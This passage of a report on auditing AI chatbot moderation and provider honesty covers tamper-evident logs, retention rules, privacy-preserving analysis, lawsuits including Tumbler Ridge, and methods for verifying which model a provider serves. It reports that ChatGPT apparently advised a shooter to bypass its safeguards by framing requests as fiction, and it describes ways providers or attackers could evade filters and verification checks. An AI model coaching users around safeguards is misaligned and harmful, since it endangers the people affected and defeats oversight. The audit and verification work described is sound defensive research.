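P₁₂ = H(L₁, L₂) and P₃₄ = H(L₃, L₄)

R = H(P₁₂, P₃₄)

The operator publishes only R, the root. Suppose the student's entry is e₃. The operator gives the auditor e₃, L₄ and P₁₂, and the auditor then

1. hashes e₃ to get L₃,
2. combines L₃ with L₄ to get P₃₄,
3. combines P₁₂ with P₃₄ to get a root, and compares it with the published R.

The auditor never sees the other three entries, which may belong to other users. The proof also stays short as the log grows. For a log of a million entries, it needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes long.

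The same structure can show that the operator has only added to the log. If the operator adds four entries, the new root is H(R, P₅₆₇₈), where P₅₆₇₈ combines the hashes of those entries. Anyone who saved R can ask for P₅₆₇₈ and check that the old log is still inside the new one. Outsiders should also compare roots with each other, because a dishonest operator could keep two logs and show each audience a different root.

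None of this proves that every event was logged. If the service handled five exchanges and the operator entered four, the tree would still be valid. It would also be valid if the operator had entered a false score. Numbering the entries doesn't prove the log is complete, because the operator can leave out an exchange before giving it a number.

Users could detect some omissions from a published log if the service returned a signed receipt with each answer, containing the hash of its log entry. A receipt that matches nothing in the log proves that an entry is missing. If the operator had left out a random 1% of exchanges, 300 independent checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. However, few users would check, and only the person holding the receipt for a missing entry can expose that gap. A valid receipt also doesn't prove that the stated model wrote the answer, which requires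 a separate technical check.

### How long the companies keep records

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each described their retention rules on their privacy and help pages. These were the main ones in late 2025:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | The same, but up to 5 years if the user allows training | 18 months by default; 72 hours if the user turns off saved activity |
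| Flagged or reviewed chats | Longer than 30 days if security or the law requires it | Up to 2 years | Up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers have read |
| Classifier scores | Up to 30 days in the API's abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 7 years for flagged chats | No separate period |
| Business customers with zero data retention | No prompts or outputs in abuse logs, except images flagged as suspected child sexual abuse material | No stored prompts or outputs in most cases, but classifier results remain | Cloud customers can turn off caching and seek an exemption from abuse logging |

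Companies change how long they keep records, as Anthropic did for its Fable models, so an auditor needs the retention policy that applied on the day of the exchange.

Anthropic can keep its filter's scores for up to five years after deleting the text they describe. During that time, an auditor could count how often the filter flagged something but could not check whether the flags were correct. Under zero data retention, the text is deleted almost immediately, so an auditor has to send test prompts or ask the customer for its own copies to measure what the filter missed.

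Police and other government agencies can send a company a preservation request, which asks it to keep an account's data while they obtain a warrant or other legal order. In the United States such a request lasts 90 days. It only helps if the data still exists when the request arrives. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* lists seven preservation requests in the second half of 2025, covering 29 accounts. The company also received two requests for the content of chats, covering eight accounts, and provided data both times. It received 20 requests for information such as names and email addresses, and provided data for seven.

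### Studying chats without reading them

Searching unflagged conversations for missed content exposes private chats. Anthropic built a system called Clio to study conversations without having employees read them. According to *Clio* (2024), it shows patterns across millions of conversations in roughly the way that Google Trends does for searches. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how such systems can leak private information, breaks the privacy protections into stages:

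1. A language model summarizes one aspect of each chat, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out identifying details.
2. Software groups similar summaries into clusters.
3. The system removes clusters with too few chats or users, for example fewer than 50 chats.
4. A model describes each remaining cluster, and another model grades the description from 1 (contains names or other identifiers) to 5 (only general details).

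Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic chats with known topics. Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with about 5% for random guessing. That is accurate enough to learn what people commonly use Claude for. But real chats are messier than synthetic ones, and the test did not measure how well Clio finds harm.

Clio can also help check filters. Anthropic compared Clio's clusters with flags from its existing classifiers and found that the classifiers had missed some harmful translation requests and flagged harmless chats about job applications and Dungeons & Dragons.

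The minimum cluster size protects privacy but hides rare misuse. At the earlier example's rate of 10 dangerous exchanges per million, Clio would need about 5 million exchanges to expect 50 dangerous ones, even if each came from a separate chat and all were grouped in the same cluster. Clio is therefore much better suited to finding a spam campaign than a lone user asking about nerve agents.

Requiring at least 50 chats per cluster also protects privacy less than it might seem to. An attacker who knows a little about someone could submit 49 similar chats in the hope that the 50th in the cluster belongs to that person. Counting users instead of chats makes this harder, but an attacker with many accounts could still do it. The model that grades the descriptions may also fail to detect that an ordinary-looking medical detail came from one person.

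Researchers at Google proposed a stricter alternative, called Urania, in 2025. It uses differential privacy, which adds random noise so that one person's chat can have only a small effect on what the system publishes. If M is the system, and D and D′ are two sets of chats that differ in one chat, then for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. Differential privacy's guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows or submits, while Clio's separate safeguards offer no such guarantee. However, the added noise hides small clusters, which makes rare misuse even harder to see.

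### The moderation scores in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco for product liability and negligence. Their case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, relies in part on the company's own moderation scores.

The parents allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. According to Tech Policy Press, 181 of these scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. If that is right, more than half of the flagged messages scored 50% or lower, so the threshold for flagging was fairly low. An automatic response triggered only by scores above 90% would have applied to 23 messages.

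They also allege that Adam's last photo of a noose scored 0% for self-harm risk, Courthouse News reported, although earlier chats had included 42 discussions of hanging. A classifier that scores each image separately can easily make this mistake because a picture of a knotted rope is ambiguous without the conversation. The 377 flags would have been a strong warning if the system had added them up.

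Anyone can send an old message to OpenAI's moderation endpoint and get a score from the current classifier, so a score alone doesn't show what the company's systems detected while Adam was alive. To prove that, the parents would need the original scores with their times and classifier versions. They would also need a record of the action that followed each flag, because a flag sent to a reviewer means something different from one that nobody saw.

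OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying that a "full reading" of the chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause the death and that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Both sides cite counts from the same conversations, but neither count shows what the chatbot wrote at the moments of greatest danger, so a court would have to read the exchanges.

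The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in the San Francisco court. In December 2026, the families suing there still did not know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

### Twenty million chats in the *New York Times* case

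*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and other news organizations later joined. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their work. OpenAI had been deleting chats under its normal rules, including chats users had chosen to delete.

The court worried that deleted chats might differ from the surviving ones. A proposed order in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, describes a hypothetical, raised at a January hearing, in which people who use ChatGPT to get around a paywall delete their chats to avoid liability. If 3,000 relevant chats had existed and users had deleted 1,000, even a complete search of the rest would find only 2,000, and a larger sample would not correct the error.

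In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises to users. It had to keep newly deleted chats until late September.

The *Times* asked for a sample of 120 million chats, and OpenAI offered 20 million, which it estimated would take about 12 weeks to anonymize, according to The Decoder (2025). OpenAI later proposed to search those 20 million itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work, a search that ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* says was meant to replace full production. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Stein found that Wang had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the chats, according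 to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

OpenAI (2025) argued that more than 99.99% of the 20 million chats had nothing to do with the publishers' claims, which leaves fewer than 2,000 relevant ones. This is a reasonable privacy argument, since millions of uninvolved people wrote the others, but the rarity of relevant chats is also a reason to want a large sample. If 2,000 chats were relevant, the 95% margin of error on their frequency would be about 4% of the estimate. A sample of 200,000 chats would contain about 20 relevant ones, and the margin would be about 44%.

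The dispute over searching is about recall, the share of relevant chats that a search finds. A search for "New York Times" would miss an answer that copied three paragraphs without naming the newspaper, and the publishers would never see that answer. One compromise would be to plant 100 chats containing known passages, let the company search, and count how many of them it finds.

In March 2026, Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs show what the model did without the filter, while later logs would mostly show the combined effect of the model and the filter. Both sides can separate the two periods only if OpenAI recorded when the filter went live.

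In July, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it deleted conversation logs and hid for two years that it had tools for searching its data (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment (ABC News, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). As of November 2, the court had not ruled on the two sides' requests to decide the copyright claims without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

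### The account banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school. OpenAI's misuse scanning had detected Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier. The company acknowledged that it banned the account in June 2025 but did not tell the police, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

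The automated check therefore worked, and the dispute is about what people did next. OpenAI told 1130 NewsRadio that it had considered a referral but decided that the activity didn't meet its threshold (*Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*). The victims' lawyers allege that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat of serious harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). One complaint also alleges that OpenAI's leadership overruled its safety team (Michigan Public, 2026). A log of each reviewer's recommendation, the final decision and the referral policy then in force could settle much of this dispute.

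OpenAI has said that Van Rootselaar opened a second account after the ban and kept using ChatGPT. Logs organized by account would not by themselves show that the same person held both accounts. To link them, an operator would have to compare payment details, devices or writing style, which means collecting more information about all users.

Hindsight makes the referral decision look easier than it was. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI reviews 1,000 similar accounts a year and one of the users goes on to attack someone. Reporting all of them would send police 999 reports about people who never attack anyone. That may still be worth it, given how serious it is to fail to report an attacker, but a single case doesn't show how many accounts reviewers considered or what happened afterwards, and both are needed to choose a sensible threshold for reporting.

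OpenAI faces 41 lawsuits over the shooting. In November it asked a federal judge in California to dismiss them all, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the US Constitution protects conversations with chatbots as speech. It also asked the court to keep the chat logs sealed.

On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley mostly refused a request to seal the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations and set their release for December 8, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Conversations with advice on making weapons will be withheld while the parties work out how to seal them. Corley found that OpenAI hadn't shown that a US law on the privacy of electronic communications applies to ChatGPT. *Mother Jones* had already reported that ChatGPT advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by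 calling the scenarios fictional. The logs should help outsiders check that report and judge whether a filter should have flagged the advice.

### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

OpenAI argued for privacy in both the *Times* and Tumbler Ridge cases and lost on the main point both times. It had its own reasons for wanting the chats kept from its opponents or the public, so its arguments are weak evidence of what users want. The privacy interests in the two cases were very different. The Tumbler Ridge logs belong to one dead person whose conversations are central to the case. The 20 million chats in the *Times* case came from people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit and had no practical way to object. Removing names doesn't fully protect them, because a chat that mentions an unusual illness and a small town may still identify its author.

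Keeping all records would make later investigations easier, but it would also create an enormous store of intimate material that hackers, lawyers and governments could try to obtain. Deleting records quickly protects users, but it also protects the operator by making it harder to prove that its filters failed.

For statistical questions, a random sample avoids most of this conflict. On a service with 100 million exchanges, the 96,000 that reviewers had to read in the earlier example would be less than 0.1%. The operator has to draw the sample before users delete anything and before it knows which chats will embarrass it. It could then delete the rest on schedule.

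A sample that small would almost certainly not contain the student's blocked request. For individual disputes, the operator could keep a salted hash and the decision record, and let the student supply the text. This works when the user wants the truth to come out, but not when the user is the danger, as in Tumbler Ridge, or has died without leaving a copy. There is therefore a good case for keeping seriously flagged conversations longer. A two-year retention period would have covered the eight months between Van Rootselaar's ban and the shooting, but a 30-day period would not. Longer retention is also another reason to care about false positives, because people flagged by mistake lose more privacy than anyone else.

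## Technical checks that the stated model was used

A tamper-evident log can show that an operator hasn't changed a stored answer, but not which model wrote it. A provider that advertises a large model could serve a smaller one, log its answers unaltered under the large model's name, and pass every check of the log.

A provider that deliberately changes the model would usually do so to save money. It can switch to a smaller model or quantize the advertised one, which means storing the model's numbers with fewer bits. Other changes are accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept the most likely tokens from being chosen, so that some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

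Whether a provider uses the stated model matters for filter audits because measured error rates apply only to the system tested. A cheaper model may refuse less often, and a probe trained on one model's activations may not work on another's. A provider could also quantize or replace a guard model.

### Comparing samples of answers

An auditor who can only send prompts can compare the service's answers with those of a copy known to be genuine. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this in four steps:

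1. Choose about 25 prompts and collect ten answers to each from the service and ten from the genuine copy.
2. Measure how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions where they have the same token or character.
3. Average the similarity within the genuine answers (S_GG), within the service's answers (S_SS), and between the two sets (S_GS). The distance between the sets is S_GG + S_SS − 2 × S_GS.
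4. Repeat the calculation many times with two sets of genuine answers to see how large the distance gets by chance. Flag the service if its distance is larger than, say, 95% of those.

If both sets come from the same model, the three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero. The auditor chooses the false-alarm rate in the last step. At a rate of 5%, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five open-weight models. When Gao and colleagues substituted a different model altogether, the test detected every swap except about a quarter of those between some closely related Llama models.

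"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" tested 31 endpoints in summer 2024, each a Llama model offered by one of nine companies, and flagged 11 because their outputs differed from those of Meta's released weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. At the 1% false-alarm rate used, chance alone would produce less than one flag on average. The test doesn't show why an endpoint differs. The paper discloses that co-author Percy Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

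*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later found that the test's power to detect quantization of smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, about what flagging services at random would achieve at a 5% false-alarm rate. The paper also measured large distances between copies of the same model at a reputable provider, because different inference software can change the answers. A provider can make detection harder still by using the cheaper model for only a random share of requests.

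Nobody outside the company has a copy of a closed model such as Claude. An auditor can still compare this month's answers with last month's, which may reveal a change but can't show which version was advertised.

### Why the same model gives different answers

Chatbots usually pick each token partly at random, but their answers can vary even without this randomness. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a Qwen3 model received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, despite always taking the most likely token.

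Rounding can make the same model give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics processor (GPU) adds thousands of numbers in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests it is handling. The resulting differences are tiny, but one of them can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the answers diverge from then on.

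A verifier can avoid this problem by replaying the answer instead of generating a new one. It feeds the provider's finished text into a trusted copy of the model, which calculates what it would have generated at each position given the same preceding text, so one early difference doesn't affect everything after it. Replaying is often three to five times as fast as generating because the copy can process all the tokens at once.

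The replayed numbers still won't match exactly, so the verifier needs a tolerance. Researchers usually run the genuine model on several kinds of hardware and software, record how far the results differ, and set the tolerance above that range.

### Recomputing on a trusted copy

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, have the provider save a fingerprint of the model's activations with each answer:

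1. Every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer and their positions. Rounding affects large values least.
2. It compresses them into 258 bytes.
3. The verifier replays the answer and finds the 128 largest activations in its own copy.
4. It compares the two sets. Computers store a number as a fraction and a power of two, such as 1.5 × 2³. The verifier counts how many of the 128 values have a different power of two, then checks how far the fractions differ in the rest.

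The answer fails if more than 38 powers differ, or if the fractions are too far apart on average. The tests left a wide gap on either side of that threshold:

| What changed | Mismatched powers, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Only the hardware or software | At most 28 |
| A hidden instruction in the prompt, such as to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| The model | At least 125 |

TOPLOC made no errors in these tests. But Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after looking at the error measurements, and their hardware comparison used 400 prompts on each of three models, so by the rule of three the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.25% of answers. TOPLOC adds little overhead for the provider, about 0.26 milliseconds and 8 bytes per token.

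The method has trouble distinguishing 8-bit from 16-bit versions of a model unless the hardware matches. More seriously, a fingerprint shows only that the stated model processed the text, not that the model wrote it. A provider could write the answer with a small model, run the finished text through the large model once, and submit the large model's fingerprint. This would still cost the provider less than writing the answer with the large model.

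Karvonen and colleagues close this gap by checking how the provider chose each token. A language model gives every possible next token a score, ℓ. Common sampling software adds random noise, g, multiplied by a temperature setting, T, and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a starting number called a seed. A verifier that knows the seed can reproduce the noise and calculate

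gap = (ℓ_v + T × g_v) − (ℓ_p + T × g_p)

Here v is the token the verifier would have picked and p is the one the provider returned. In more than 98% of cases they are the same token and the gap is zero. If the verifier's choice has a total of 5.02, rounding could easily explain a provider's token with a total of 5.00, but almost certainly not one with a total of 2. The verifier limits the effect of extreme gaps, averages over many tokens, and compares the result with honest runs.

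On the hardest to check of the three models tested, a 4-bit version scored worse than the stated model over 99.9% of the time with 300 tokens. With about 1,000 tokens, detection was nearly perfect even at false-alarm rates below 1%. Subtler changes, such as compressing only the model's stored memory of the conversation, took thousands of tokens to detect. The standard score failed to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 even with 10,000 tokens.

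A second version of the method compares compressed activations, as TOPLOC does, and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantization. It doesn't require the seed, but it can't identify which model generated the text.

The tolerance is partly a matter of judgment. One honest setup that ran other software differed from the reference about as much as the memory compression did. A tolerance wide enough to accept that setup would also have accepted the compression, so Karvonen and colleagues left the setup out of their main analysis.

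A November 2025 check of five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B used about 500,000 tokens from each. The temperature was set to zero, which removes the sampling noise and the need for a seed. Groq's results were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their difference, so a failed check doesn't prove that a provider served a worse model. A dishonest provider could also pass the check by serving the full model only when the temperature is zero.

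All these replay methods require the model's weights, so customers can use the methods only on open-weight models. For a closed model, the developer would have to run the checks itself or trust an auditor with a copy of the weights.

### Committing to a secret model

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, a paper from February 2026, propose a way to audit a closed model without revealing its weights:

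1. The provider publishes a hash of the full-precision model, which commits it to that model.
2. It logs the scores behind each token, which take about a kilobyte per token or less, and sends the user a hash of them with each answer.
3. The auditor sends prompts that look like any customer's. Only after receiving an answer does it reveal itself and demand a proof.
4. The provider reruns the request on the committed model, forcing it to follow the same tokens. It proves how far the logged scores were from the recomputed ones.
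5. The auditor flags the request if too many tokens are too far off.

One measure of the gap between the two sets of token probabilities is half their total difference. For Llama 3 70B, this distance exceeded 0.1 for 0.017% of tokens in honest runs, 1.7% in runs of an 8-bit version, and 11% when a much smaller Llama model wrote the answer.

Logging reduced the provider's output by 1% or less. A proof took 400 to 900 times as long as an ordinary run, but the provider has to make one only when the auditor asks. The check flagged 42% to 99% of requests served by a smaller model, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of those served by an 8-bit version.

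The published hash doesn't show that the committed model is the one the company advertises. An evaluator that tested the model before release could confirm the match by hashing the weights it tested and comparing the two hashes. Guo and colleagues also assume that the provider cheats to save money. They don't consider a provider that would spend extra to serve an altered model, perhaps to please a government.

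### How many requests to check

Using another model for only a few requests saves little money, so a provider that cheats for profit has to do it often, and a random sample can catch it. If a provider serves 5% of requests with another model, and a check always detects a substitution, each random check has a 95% chance of finding nothing. The chance that 60 checks all find nothing is 0.95^60, or about 5%, so 60 checks have about a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution.

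If a check can fail, let s be the share of requests that are substituted, d the chance that a check detects a substituted request, and n the number of checks. The chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − s × d)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/(s × d). With 5% of requests substituted:

| Chance that a check detects a substitution | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 59 |
| 42% (lowest rate for a smaller model in *IMMACULATE*) | 142 |
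| 10% | 598 |
| 1.3% (lowest rate for an 8-bit version) | About 4,600 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of requests, so 60 perfect checks work as well for a billion requests as for a million. But the provider must not be able to recognize the checks, and the auditor has to spread them across times, customers and topics. Otherwise a provider that downgrades its model only at busy hours could pass an audit done at night. The auditor also has to allow for disclosed fallbacks. When a biology question is passed from Fable to Opus, the auditor should check whether Opus generated the answer.

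With a 1% false-alarm rate, 60 checks of an honest provider have a 45% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so a single flag isn't enough to accuse anyone.

Guo and colleagues suggest making 3,000 checks a day and tolerating up to three flags. They estimate a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000, at which an honest provider would almost never fail. But they saw no false alarms in their tests and extrapolated the rate from the shape of the data. If a test of 3,000 honest requests produced no false alarms, the rule of three could rule out only false-alarm rates above 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, an honest provider would fail on about 35% of days. A provider that cheated on 10% of requests, with a 1% chance of detection each time, would fail about as often if there were no false alarms. The auditor therefore needs to test many more honest requests before relying on the daily rule.

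### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't easily read or change. The chip can then provide an attestation, which is a signed statement of the software it is running:

1. The chip computes a hash of the software as it loads. The software can in turn check the hash of the model it loads.
2. The chip signs the result with a key from its manufacturer.
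3. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one the provider published.

This check compares software and weights instead of the model's calculations, so it doesn't need a tolerance for rounding. The hashes either match or they don't, so it has no statistical detection rate. Even a harmless update will fail the check until the provider publishes a new hash. The customer also has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken the chip's protection.

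Guo and colleagues cite a slowdown of about 20% on Nvidia's H100 chips. They consider limited hardware support a bigger obstacle, because only certain Nvidia GPUs support the feature, and companies that use Google or Amazon chips would need a costly redesign. Their own prototype makes its proofs inside a protected area of an ordinary processor, so it doesn't need secure GPUs, but it still relies on secure hardware.

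### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider commits to the model's weights, runs the model, and produces a mathematical proof that those weights give this answer for this prompt. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip, and a false proof has a negligible chance of passing.

The main problem is the computing time. Ong and colleagues quote 986 seconds to generate a proof and 803 seconds to check it for the zkLLM system running a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Karvonen and colleagues quote the same two numbers, but as the times to make a commitment and a proof, respectively. Both papers multiply the numbers by 2,000 to get about 23 and 18 days for a 2,000-token answer.

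Those totals may be far too high. A provider needs to commit to its weights only once, and a proof could in principle cover the whole finished answer in one pass, as a replay does. If so, 60 proofs at 803 seconds each would take about 13 hours, which is feasible for an occasional audit.

Rounding would still be a problem because these systems prove exact calculations. In the comparison by Ong and colleagues, zkLLM rejects every honest run that has ordinary rounding differences. The calculations also use whole numbers, which GPUs handle inefficiently, and since the provider doesn't know which requests an auditor will pick, it would have to serve all of them in this slower form.

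### Marks in reasoning summaries

Some services show users a short summary of the model's reasoning along with the answer. In October 2026, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, used these summaries to check a model's identity. Their method, SUMMARK, works as follows:

1. The auditor secretly assigns each model a list containing about 30% of all tokens. The lists overlap only partly.
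2. The auditor trains a small add-on for each model that makes it use the tokens on its list more often, but only in summaries.
3. During an audit, the auditor counts the listed tokens in a summary and compares the count with what is normal for the claimed model.

If C is the count, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for genuine summaries of that length, the score is

Z = (C − μ) / σ

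For example, if genuine summaries contain 100 listed tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 8, a summary with 60 would score −5 and fail.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, SUMMARK detected an average of 99.9% of substitutions on math problems, 97.5% on general questions and 100% on code. The lowest rate for any pair of models was 87.4%. The main tests used four small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The add-ons barely affected the quality of the answers. SUMMARK detected quantized models less consistently. For the smallest model, it flagged between 4% and 45% of summaries from an 8-bit version, depending on the subject.

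Rewriting the summaries through a second language reduced average detection to 79%, and to 57% for the worst pair. A provider could also train a cheaper model to imitate marked summaries. In the worst case, 63% of these forgeries passed as genuine.

The method requires the provider's cooperation, because the auditor needs access to each model beforehand and the provider has to run the add-on. It also verifies only the summary, so a provider could have the advertised model write the summaries and a cheaper one write the answers, unless another check confirms that the same model wrote both.

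### Filters that run on encrypted prompts

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. A user could send a chatbot an encrypted question and get an encrypted answer that only the user can read. An ordinary filter wouldn't work on such a service because it couldn't read the question.

In September 2026, Min, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HE-Guardrail*, ran filters on the encrypted prompts themselves. The filter produces an encrypted number g, which is close to 1 for a safe request and close to 0 for a harmful one. The server then combines the model's answer Y with a standard refusal R:

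Z = g × Y + (1 − g) × R + noise

The user decrypts the answer if g is close to 1 and the refusal if g is close to 0. Because g is never exactly 0, a faint trace of the blocked answer would remain, so the server adds random noise to hide it.

The researchers tested Llama Guard 3 and two filters that use the main model's internal calculations. The encrypted filters made the same decision as the ordinary versions 99.7% of the time:

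| Filter | Attacks that passed the filter | Attacks that produced a harmful answer | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 11.0% | None |
| Llama Guard 3 | 38.7% | 7.1% | 33 of 1,805 (1.8%) |
| JBShield | 77.0% | 11.0% | 1 of 1,805 (0.06%) |
| GradSafe | 62.3% | 10.8% | 3 of 1,805 (0.17%) |

The attack figures are averages over six types of attack. JBShield blocked nearly a quarter of the attacks but didn't reduce the number of harmful answers, so it blocked only attacks that would have failed anyway. All three filters let through at least 98.5% of attacks spread over several messages. Encryption rarely changed a filter's decision, so these weaknesses come from the filters themselves.

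Running Llama Guard separately took about 140 gigabytes of extra GPU memory. Sharing the main model's encrypted data avoided this but halved the number of requests the system could handle at once. With a second GPU, the filters added no delay, because generating the encrypted answer took longer than running the filters.

The operator never sees the prompt, the answer or the filter's decision, so it can't have a person review flags, look for a pattern of misuse across an account, or count blocked requests. Reviewers also can't sample unflagged exchanges to estimate what the filter missed. On such a service, OpenAI's scanning could not have alerted staff to the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account. As with zero data retention, an auditor would have to rely on test prompts and copies that users supply.

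Min and colleagues assume that the server follows the procedure. If a server skipped the filter and always returned the model's answer, the encryption would not reveal it.

### Checking the filter as well

A provider could pass every check of its main model and still run a poor filter, or none at all. The commitment in *IMMACULATE* covers only the main model. To include the filter, the provider would also have to commit to

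- the filter's weights and, for a guard model, the written policy it reads;
- the thresholds and the formula for combining scores;
- what the service does after a flag.

The auditor also has to confirm that the filter read the text the user sent or received. Otherwise the provider could run the committed filter on harmless text and attach the result to a different exchange.

A verifier can replay a guard model like any other language model. Rounding matters most near the threshold. If the logged score is 0.499, the replayed score is 0.501 and the threshold is 0.5, the decisions differ even though the provider may have used the stated model. Comparing scores, with a tolerance, is therefore better than comparing decisions. For a filter that reads activations, such as Anthropic's probe, the verifier has to replay the main model too.

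Random checks can also catch a provider that skips its filter on some requests. The log would have to mark disclosed exceptions, such as Microsoft's 2024 practice of letting requests through when its filter was down.

These checks don't measure how accurate the filter is. Even if a provider proved that it ran a crude keyword filter on every exchange, an auditor would still need labeled samples to measure how much the filter missed.

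## Inspection under law and by agreement

An operator can prove that it ran a filter on every exchange without measuring how many mistakes the filter made. Some laws require that measurement, and others give outsiders a right to inspect the company. Since autumn 2026, a few evaluators have also worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI under voluntary agreements.

### Error rates in EU transparency reports

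Under the EU's Digital Services Act, all but small online services must publish a report on their content moderation once a year, and very large services must do so twice a year. Since July 2025 they have had to use the templates in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024). Each operator measures its own systems and writes its own report, which it must keep public for at least five years.

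The Act requires operators to report indicators of the accuracy and possible rate of error of automated moderation. The templates more specifically require them to give accuracy, precision and recall for each classifier that removes content automatically, and to explain how they calculated these figures. Wei and colleagues had recommended something similar. The templates include the false-positive rate only in a list of optional examples.

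Operators also have to report a measure of exposure, such as the share of all views that went to illegal or prohibited content, which is a kind of base rate. Where possible, they should describe how error rates differ between demographic or other groups.

Under the instructions, operators report recall "for automatically removed content", but a sample of removed content contains nothing the filter missed, so recall would always be 100% and accuracy would equal precision. Operators also choose the sample and only have to describe how they chose it.

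If accuracy (A), precision (P) and recall (R) come from one sample, anyone can work out the false-positive rate. Let π be the share of prohibited items in the sample. False positives are then πR(1 − P)/P of all items, and misses are π(1 − R). Together they make up the error rate, 1 − A, so

π = (1 − A) / (R(1 − P)/P + 1 − R)

false-positive rate = πR(1 − P) / (P(1 − π))

No AI company's numbers are in the first large comparison of these reports, but it shows what the templates produce. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures that eight social media platforms reported for the second half of 2025. The last two columns here apply the formulas to six of them:

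| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share prohibited | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | About 1% or less | About 0.02% or less |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% | About 0.1% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% | About 11% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% | About 0.6% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86% | 0.15% | About 1% | About 0.0003% |
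| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible | Impossible |

Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% even though its systems missed nearly half the prohibited content. A filter that never flagged anything would have matched YouTube's accuracy to two decimal places. Because YouTube's recall for ads was 99.96%, its near-zero recall for other content may reflect an odd definition of recall rather than a filter that hardly works.

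Snapchat's three numbers can't come from one sample, because with 94% precision and 95% recall, accuracy can't be much below 90%, whatever the mix of content. The numbers may be averages over different samples or countries.

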